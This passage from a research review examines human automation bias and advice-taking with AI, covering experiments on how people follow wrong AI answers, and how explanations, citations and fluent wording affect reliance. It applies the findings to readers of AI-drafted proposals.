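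The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Other experiments suggest it can be. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 American clinicians on treating acute respiratory failure. The clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time alone and significantly less often with inaccurate advice from an AI that wasn't a chatbot. When the system withheld advice that was likely to be wrong, accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the missing recommendation as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an omission error like those Skitka's students made.

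Real advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and it can still improve accuracy overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 65% of the time.

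Physicians adopted correct advice in 34% of cases when it had no supporting citation and 77% when it had one, but their resistance to wrong advice dropped from 92% to 35%. The citation seems to have made advice more convincing whether or not it was right, though the cases with and without citations may have differed in other ways too. This weakens the case for linking claims to their sources to help reviewers find errors, because a reviewer may accept the link as proof without following it.

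Physicians did better with more information about each AI recommendation in a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy and a coloured rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations.

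People may also keep their own reading of the facts but follow the AI when deciding what to do about them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave radiology residents wrong estimates of the risk that a breast scan showed cancer. Residents changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. A study that measured only how residents classified the scans would have missed most of this influence.

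### What carries over to judging prose

Automation bias persists with new AI tools, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare for governments. They add that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Much of the evidence concerns short-term use, and researchers have little access to records of how people use AI in practice.

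In one experiment, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more when an output is harder to verify. Trattner's model looks more realistic here than Lijo's, in which a well-informed reviewer checks for longer when checking becomes moderately harder. Both findings apply readily to drafts, since rewriting a paragraph takes much more effort than clicking "approve".

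Bengio and colleagues also treat shifts in people's opinions caused by a chatbot's writing help as a similar pattern. That stretches the concept, because changing one's mind after reading an argument is not necessarily a mistake, unlike a student's decision to follow the aid when an accurate gauge contradicts it.

The outputs in most of these experiments were also very short. A radiologist sees one suggested rating and can compare it with the image. A four-paragraph proposal contains dozens of claims and choices, and a reader who corrects one sentence may feel that she has checked enough. Even the physicians judged advice about a single written case with a diagnosis to find. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from such fixed texts or from structured tasks.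 Clinicians who approve drafted messages to patients have to judge tone and completeness as well as facts.

Participants often knew more about the aid's reliability than a reader of drafts does. Skitka's students were explicitly warned, and Dratsch's radiologists had already used the aid on ten cases, although that experience misled them. The aids also failed unusually often. In the flight task, the aid gave wrong advice on 6% of events and missed another 6%. The advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial, while the lung pathology AI was wrong about 2% of the time. People would probably be less prepared for rarer errors. However, no real patient depended on the answers in the Pakistani trial, and physicians might check more carefully when one does.

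Omission errors seem the most likely to carry over to AI-written drafts. A draft that leaves out the resident's main concern is like an aid that fails to signal an event, because nothing prompts her to look for what is missing. In one respect she is worse off than the students, whose gauges stayed accurate whatever the aid signaled, because a draft may change the opinion she has to check it against.

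## Experiments on taking advice from people and machines

Skitka's students could see the aid's recommendation while they were still deciding what to do. Psychologists who study advice usually ask people to commit to an answer before hearing anyone else's, and people who have already committed tend to use advice too little.

### The weight people give to advice

The standard experiment is the judge-advisor system, which *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits to Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. A participant, called the judge, makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. Suppose she first guesses that a bowl of rice contains 100 calories, an adviser suggests 140, and she settles on 112. She has moved 12 of the 40 calories that separated her from the adviser, so the weight of advice is:

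(112 − 100)/(140 − 100) = 0.3

A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the same three stages for yes-or-no predictions with advice from an AI. A yes-or-no answer can't move part of the way towards the advice, so the natural measure is how often people switch answers.

In experiments with numerical estimates, judges typically give advice an average weight of about 0.3, which is usually too low. If the judge and the adviser are equally well informed and make independent errors, the weight should be 0.5, because averaging their estimates cancels some of the error. If the rice contains 125 calories, the average of 120 is off by 5, while the judge's estimate of 112 is off by 13.

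*Seeking advice* calls the underweighting of advice the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) described it as egocentric discounting and measured it in three studies in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. Researchers also often cite Bonaccio and Dalal's (2006) review of the field, *Advice taking and decision-making*. For example, *Too arrogant for their own good* cites it for the finding that people favour their own first estimates.

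An average weight of 0.3 can result from very different responses to advice. If 40% of judges ignore the advice and 60% average it with their own estimate, the average weight is 0.3, although no judge gave the advice that weight. Ignoring advice is common. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods, then showed them five other people's estimates. The students kept their own first number 52.5% of the time.

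Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think this happens because a judge knows the reasons for her own estimate but sees only the adviser's conclusion. They consider three other explanations. Her first estimate may anchor her final one. She may want to be consistent, although that motive should be weak when she answers neutral questions alone at a computer and is paid for accuracy. Or she may think she is better than the adviser, but that wouldn't explain why judges give more weight to better advice and less weight to any advice when they know the subject well.

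Jaquiery, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, questions whether discounting advice is a mistake. Advisers in these experiments have no reason to mislead participants, who would earn more if they took more advice. But participants bring habits from a world where advisers sometimes have reason to mislead, and where trusting people too much can have very bad consequences.

If Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's explanation is right, people should discount an AI draft less than they discount a number given without explanation, because a draft usually gives reasons for what it proposes. The resident who reads that volunteers would keep the computer room's costs low has been given an argument for volunteers, and may have none of her own against them.

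### Human and algorithmic advisers

Two influential papers seem to disagree about whether people trust algorithms more or less than they trust other people. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants saw forecasts by a statistical model, by a person, by both or by neither. One task was to use MBA students' applications to predict how well they would do. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They had also seen its mistakes, and people lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistakes.

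In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the judge-advisor system and changed only the label on the advice. In one experiment, people estimated a person's weight from a photograph. They gave the advice a weighting of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. People also relied more on advice labelled as algorithmic when forecasting song popularity and romantic attraction.

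The biggest difference between the designs is that Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. Yaniv and Kleinberger had already found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, so part of the aversion may be a reaction to any adviser who errs. The measures also differed. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster or the other, while Logg's could move as far towards the advice as they liked. Even a weight of 0.45 on the advice leaves slightly more than half the weight on the participant's own guess.

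The task matters too, partly because people expect AI to be good at some things and bad at others. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) compared human and AI advice that participants received after giving a first answer. It reports that both kinds of advice made people more accurate in all four datasets, and that people used the two differently largely because of beliefs they already held.

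Logg and her co-authors found that national security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, which hurt their accuracy. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which suggests that many people trust an algorithm more than a stranger but not more than themselves.

These findings mostly suggest that people who read AI drafts will show algorithm appreciation. Aversion depends on seeing the algorithm fail, and readers who check little will see few failures. Experts may be less willing to rely on a draft, but people often ask for drafts on subjects they don't know well.

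### Learning an AI's bias

Answering first doesn't fully protect people from an AI's influence if they work with it repeatedly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sadder, but participants classified 53% of all the arrays as sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers. It classified 65% of new arrays as sad, because a model can predict inconsistent answers better by exaggerating any slight tendency in them.

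New participants then judged 300 arrays. For each one they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. They changed 32.7% of the answers with which the AI disagreed, compared with about 4% when they saw no one else's answer. Participants either switched an answer completely or kept it, so this figure measures something different from the usual weight of advice, though the two look similar.

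Glickman and Sharot focused more on the answers people gave before seeing the AI's. Participants called 49.9% of arrays sad before they began working with the AI. While working with it, they called 56.3% sad in their first answers, rising to 61.4% by the last block of trials. They had learned the AI's bias and were applying it before seeing its answer for each array.

Participants who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased, partly because those people hadn't exaggerated the original bias as the model had. Participants still became more biased when told that the AI's answers came from a person, but less so than when they knew the answers came from an AI.

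Participants didn't have to be careless for this to happen. Glickman and Sharot note that learning from an AI is rational for someone who believes it is better at the task, and an accurate AI improved people's judgements. Few people have firm convictions about faces they saw for half a second, so a resident's views on parks might be much harder to shift. But an official who reads hundreds of proposals drafted by the same model could come to see its tendency to favour volunteers as normal, and then favour them in a proposal she writes herself.

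### An assistant that was sometimes wrong on purpose

In the judge-advisor system, everyone receives the advice, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide whether to ask for it. Their three preregistered experiments involved 1,372 people and seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

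Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people. The 121 who had no assistant solved 45.8% of the problems. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those two figures include problems on which they never consulted it. They opened the chat on slightly more than half the problems, and when they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8%.

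The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, while other accounts give 73%. The 80% figure comes from Study 1, and the 73% figure (73.2% before rounding) comes from all three experiments together. Both have circulated without the explanation that they count only the problems on which someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. People consulted the assistant and followed it on about 42% of all the Study 1 problems for which it was set to be wrong.

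Even 42% overstates the damage, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. Without the assistant, people got 54% of the problems wrong. Access to a wrong assistant lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, so of every 42 wrong answers that people followed, roughly 14 replaced a right answer on balance. In most of the other cases, people would probably have been wrong without help, like the pathologists who agreed with an AI's errors after making the same errors alone.

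The assistant also raised people's confidence, although it was wrong about half the time. In Study 1, average confidence was 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, and it didn't fall reliably as people saw more wrong answers. In Study 3, people reported their confidence after each problem, and it was about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong. People who were more confident still tended to be right more often.

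Study 2 gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. Accuracy without the assistant fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the time limit, people who used the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of problems when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Correct answers from the assistant therefore more than made up for the lost time. People followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But Shaw and Nave's pooled data suggest that people under the limit who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one.

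In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, while participants who got neither the rewards nor the feedback rejected 20.0%.

| Group in Study 3 | No assistant | Assistant set to be right | Assistant set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
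| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce people's uncritical reliance on AI. But in the table, bonuses and feedback improved accuracy more when people had no assistant than when the assistant was wrong. A wrong assistant lowered accuracy by about 12 points without bonuses and feedback, and by about 19 points with them. The figures without an assistant come from a single problem per person, so the increase could be due to chance. The results show that motivated people reject more bad advice, but not that they lose less accuracy to it. They also don't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, which matters because readers of AI drafts seldom get such feedback.

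Across the three experiments, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to follow them. However, participants reported their trust after the task, so some may have trusted AI more because they thought it had just helped them.

### Whether following a wrong answer is surrender

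Shaw and Nave call the behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave classified following its answer as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting its answer and finding the right one as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the wrong answer but didn't find the right one.

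This classification uses the result to infer whether people scrutinized the assistant's answer. Someone who read the assistant's explanation closely, tried the sum and still found the tempting answer convincing would be counted as surrendering. Shaw and Nave show very clearly that people's accuracy followed the assistant's, but this is weaker evidence that people had stopped thinking. They also don't regard surrender as always irrational.

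*The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) reports sustained criticism of how well the Cognitive Reflection Test measures reflection. The older test's classic questions have become familiar, so a right answer is weaker evidence that someone overcame an intuition on the spot. Brainteasers without context may also reveal little about how people reflect in messier decisions. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the Cognitive Reflection Test captures only one form of thinking and call for experiments with everyday and moral judgements.

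The wrong answers in this test are unusually hard to reject because they feel right. Some errors in a draft also feel right, such as a plausible but wrong estimate of what computers cost. Others contradict something the reader knows well, so a resident who has no children will probably notice if the proposal refers to her son.

Participants in these experiments also chose when to seek help. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw warns other researchers that showing people an AI's answer isn't the same as letting them decide whether, when and how to consult a live assistant. People probably ask for help most often when they are unsure, when they have little reason to reject what they get. The 80% rate may therefore be too high for unrequested drafts, such as the resident's proposal.

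### Whether it matters who answers first

People who have already given an estimate typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, yet Shaw and Nave's participants adopted most of the wrong answers they requested from a machine. One explanation is that people defend an answer they already have but accept the machine's answer if they see it first. If so, drafts are risky because readers see them before forming their own answer.

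But the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. People can move a calorie estimate part of the way towards advice, which they usually can't do with the answer to a brainteaser. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave reasons, and participants had chosen to ask for them. Many participants may also have had an answer in mind before they opened the chat, since they could read the problem first, but nobody asked them for it.

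Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, used five studies to test directly whether it matters if people see advice before or after making their own estimate. Some people made an estimate, received advice and then revised their estimate, while others received the advice first. Fewer of the estimates from people who saw the advice first were close to it, because they adjusted away from it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing advice first made people accept it.

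According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who decided before seeing advice were more accurate than people who saw it first. They were less influenced by bad advice, and they didn't move away from good advice. Anchoring and adjustment could explain both results. Someone who sees the advice first starts from it and then adjusts, perhaps to take account of what she knows. Adjusting makes her less accurate if the advice was good, and she may not adjust enough if it was bad. Both groups still did better than people who received no advice.

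Someone who behaved this way when reading drafts would edit sentences that were already right and only partly fix the ones that were wrong, like the restyler in the invented table of reviewers.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel kept some students from forming their own opinion by replacing the names of foods with letters, so these "blindfolded" students had only six other people's calorie estimates to go on. Their final estimates were wrong by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for students who knew the food, gave their own estimate first and then saw five others. Knowing the food made students more confident, but it also made them less accurate because they gave too much weight to their own guesses.

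In a second study, students who knew the food saw six estimates without first making their own, and gave only a final answer. Their average error was again 76 calories, and the blindfolded students' was again 66. Apparently people who know something about a question form an opinion even when nobody asks for one, and then favour the advice that agrees with it.

In a third study, blindfolded students estimated a food's calories from the advice alone, then learned the name of the food and could change their answer. They changed about 80% of their answers, but their average error stayed at about 66 calories, compared with 78 for students who had known the food from the start. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's finding that people should wait until they have seen the advice doesn't fully contradict Rader's finding that they should decide first, because the blindfolded students had several independent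 estimates, and the average of several estimates is usually better than one person's guess.

A reader of a single draft has no such average, so she is worse off than the blindfolded students, who could tell that one adviser's estimate of 320 calories was far from the others. These experiments suggest that her resistance depends less on whether she wrote something down beforehand than on whether she has an opinion to compare with the draft. If the resident cares about parks, she may object at once to taking money from them, even though she wrote nothing before reading the draft. She has no view on volunteers, so there she has only the draft to rely on.

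She could still decide that she doesn't know whether volunteers are a good idea, but advice seems to make people less willing to do that. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. "I don't know" would be a useful answer for a city that wants to know what residents think, but a page with buttons for approving and amending a draft gives her no obvious way to say it.

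The case for judging separately is strongest when the advice is a single AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which a person decides whether to accept an AI's recommendation, with one in which the person and the AI judge independently and a second person decides when they disagree. The independent arrangement was more accurate in every dataset, because people with AI advice couldn't tell well enough when it was wrong. Some of the gain may come from the second person's knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging before seeing the AI's answer. The method also can't be applied to the resident's opinions, because a second person can't decide what she thinks.

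## Experiments on explanations that come with AI answers

People may discount advice because they see the adviser's conclusion without the reasons for it. An AI can give reasons with its answer, and in several large experiments these explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because people would reject an answer if the reasons for it made no sense.

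### Explanations from an AI no better than its user

In early studies, people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

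Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and the people were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences that the researchers prepared, even when the AI's answer was wrong.

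On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Working with the AI clearly improved accuracy, but adding the explanation did not improve it further, and the same was true of the other two tasks. Accuracy did not reliably change when a researcher chose the phrases highlighted in the explanations, although more people then said the explanations were useful.

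The averages hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is right, but on the book reviews that the AI got wrong, explanations improved accuracy by about 5%. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may soon have noticed that the AI made obvious mistakes.

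### Mazes and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier experiments had mostly used explanations that weren't worth checking. A person who receives an AI's answer can do the task herself, check the AI's work, or accept the answer, and accepting it takes no effort. If checking the explanation takes about as long as doing the task, the explanation gives her no new reason to check. The LSAT explanations may have had this problem. Only 2% of the LSAT participants whose comments Bansal's team analysed mentioned using the explanations to validate the AI's answers.

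Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually set to be right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the exit was wrong.

Seeing the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits in small (10 by 10 squares) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. In large mazes (50 by 50), where finding the way out was much harder than following the path, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw it. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the same result in medium mazes, so their theory doesn't predict exactly when a task is hard enough for explanations to help.

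How often people accepted wrong exits also depended on how the path was shown. They accepted them about as often with a list of directions ("left, up, right") as with no explanation. Nobody accepted one when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, although only 15 people saw that version.

People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, they could give up some of their pay for an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted path than for the written directions. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice that depends on effort and rewards, not an inevitable result of how people think. The experiments show that both matter, though people may not be weighing them consciously.

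Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) propose as a general rule that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to the solutions of puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. For a single decision, they consider helping people verify the answer more important than accurately describing how the AI reached it.

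One paper classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation.

Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The rule could become circular if researchers call an explanation hard to check whenever it fails. The maze experiments provide better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues controlled how hard the answers were to check and preregistered most of their predictions.

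In terms of Lijo's model, a highlighted path reduces the time needed to find an error, while a merely persuasive explanation may only make the reader think an error is less likely.

### Explanations and sources from language models

In the maze experiments, the explanation for a wrong answer always contained a visible mistake. But language models often give plausible reasons for wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw a verdict and a short explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5). Others saw the same ten Wikipedia passages that ChatGPT had received.

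People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. They averaged 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. The explanation seems the better choice only when the results for ChatGPT's right and wrong verdicts are combined.

| What people saw with the claim | Their accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
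|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both the explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. Adding the passages didn't reliably prevent this, although people spent longer on each claim. Showing arguments for both sides did reliably prevent it, but people then benefited much less when ChatGPT was right. Each row is based on only 16 people, so small differences between rows mean little.

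ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. If people kept behaving as they do in the table, they would be more accurate on average with ChatGPT's explanations than with the passages, as long as it was wrong less than about 30% of the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which strengthens the case for reading only the explanation. But readers who do this will still have trouble noticing the mistakes that remain.

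In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links to sources would help. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

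| What came with Theta's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. About two-thirds wanted to ask one when they had neither sources nor an explanation, compared with 28% when they had an explanation, and it made little difference whether the answer was right.

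Most people never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and provided links, people who clicked on one gave the right answer only 37% of the time, even though the links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. People who didn't click were right 24% of the time, but those who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. On the question about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% when it was consistent. Si and colleagues likewise report that when people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself.

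A contradiction is easy to check because both conflicting statements are in the text. But only three of Theta's explanations were inconsistent, and the researchers hadn't assigned the inconsistencies at random, so something else about those questions may have made people doubtful.

### Displayed reasoning and citations

Some AI systems also show the reasoning the model produced before its answer, or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. High school graduates judged answers to science and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong.

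In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants judged 57% of the answers to be correct when they saw only the answer, 65% when they also saw the full reasoning, and 66% when they saw an argument for the answer. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76%, but acceptance of wrong answers only from about 53% to 55%. This seems at odds with the paper's conclusion that displayed reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers to about 58%, while arguments for and against it lowered acceptance to about 47%. Each group had only 25 people, so any of these differences in accepting wrong answers could be due to chance.

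Reading a model's full reasoning can take a lot of work. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in such reasoning complained that it was long, repetitive and badly structured, and some searched the web instead. Such reasoning seems more like the written directions through the maze than the highlighted path.

Citations are shorter, but people rarely follow them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had the highest click rate of the systems compared, about 12%, yet users were mostly satisfied with the answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) got a very different result by placing the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim they assessed. That share was 83% without a written explanation and 55% to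 57% with one.

In that experiment, people used the AI's wrong verdicts about 36% of the time, and written explanations made no reliable difference. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped people judge the verdicts critically. This is plausible, but every participant had access to it, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. Participants could also reject a verdict by choosing "do more research" without having to do any, whereas an employee who rejects a draft usually has to fix it.

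The form of a citation matters too. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a small window showing the analysis behind a chatbot's claim about data. People who had these citations judged wrong claims to be less accurate than people who had the program code or no explanation did. This is probably because the analysis was easier to read in the window than in the code, which supports the rule about easy checking.

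However, people who trust a model less don't always rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches claims in answers about research papers to the evidence for them. It reduced people's trust in the model, but they relied on its answers about as much as before, and several did little editing because they were short of time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to evidence that citations can instead increase trust, even when the source offers weak support, much as citations made physicians more likely to follow wrong advice.

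### A proposal that argues for itself

In most of these experiments, the researchers could remove the explanation and leave the answer, but in a proposal the two are hard to separate. The statement that volunteers will keep the computer room's costs low is both part of the plan and a reason for the resident to approve it. The nearest equivalents are the short arguments for LSAT answers and Theta's explanations. The results with those suggest that such reasons would make her more likely to approve the draft, whether or not it gets her view right. But the questions in those experiments had correct answers, and Kim and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to writing.

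The reasons in a proposal are also rarely easy to test. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits in which the task is to find the nearest one. A person who sees a path to one exit can confirm that it leads out, but would need to see the shortest path to each exit to know which is nearest. Similarly, the proposal may show that volunteers could run the room without showing that they would be better than paid staff. To judge that, the resident would need to compare the two plans, and the draft describes only one.

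Some parts of the proposal, such as whether the money should come from parks, have no ground truth, so no explanation could settle them. Fok and Weld likewise note that tasks that require judging value or taste have no correct answer that one person can demonstrate to another.

Even a reason the resident can check may not help the city learn what she thinks. Suppose she calls another community centre and confirms that volunteers save money. She now has better grounds for supporting the plan, but she has learned nothing about whether the draft represented the view she started with. Comparing the draft with the line she typed, which mentions neither volunteers nor the parks budget, would be an easier and more relevant test. It would show her what the model had added, though she would still have to decide whether she agreed with it.

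## Experiments on fluent and confident wording

The resident responds both to a proposal's content, including its reasons, and to how well it is written. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers have to change a text's wording or appearance without changing its claims. Psychologists did this decades before language models existed, mostly with single sentences and sometimes by changing only the colour of the letters.

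### Why easy reading can feel like truth

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz asked 229 students whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half of the 32 statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students called the easy-to-read statements true more often.

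Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, explain this by comparing it with familiarity. A sentence is easier to process the second time. People notice the ease but can't tell whether it comes from having read the sentence before or from clear lettering, and if they have no better evidence, they take it as a sign of truth. In their review *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) add that legible handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent make a message easy to process.

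The effect of colour was small, with a d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of only 0.13. Repetition had a larger effect, with a d of 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010). In a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues, for example, people rated forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and later rated a second set of forty, half of which they had already heard. They rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true.

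Repetition can make people more likely to believe a statement even if they were originally told it was false. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which Begg and colleagues told participants that either the male speakers' statements or the female speakers' statements were all false. Participants later judged those false statements true more often than statements they had never heard. Apparently the statements still felt familiar after people had forgotten who said them.

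An experiment with sayings comes closer to testing polished prose because it varied the wording. People were more likely to judge "Birds of a feather flock together" true than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", which means the same but doesn't rhyme.

These experiments don't show that a well-written proposal will persuade someone. The participants were judging trivia and sayings, often with no other evidence, while the resident knows something about her neighbourhood. Repetition had a larger effect than easy reading, and it may also matter more for AI drafts, because an official who reads many proposals by one model may meet the same claim dozens of times.

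### Hard-to-read text does not make people think harder

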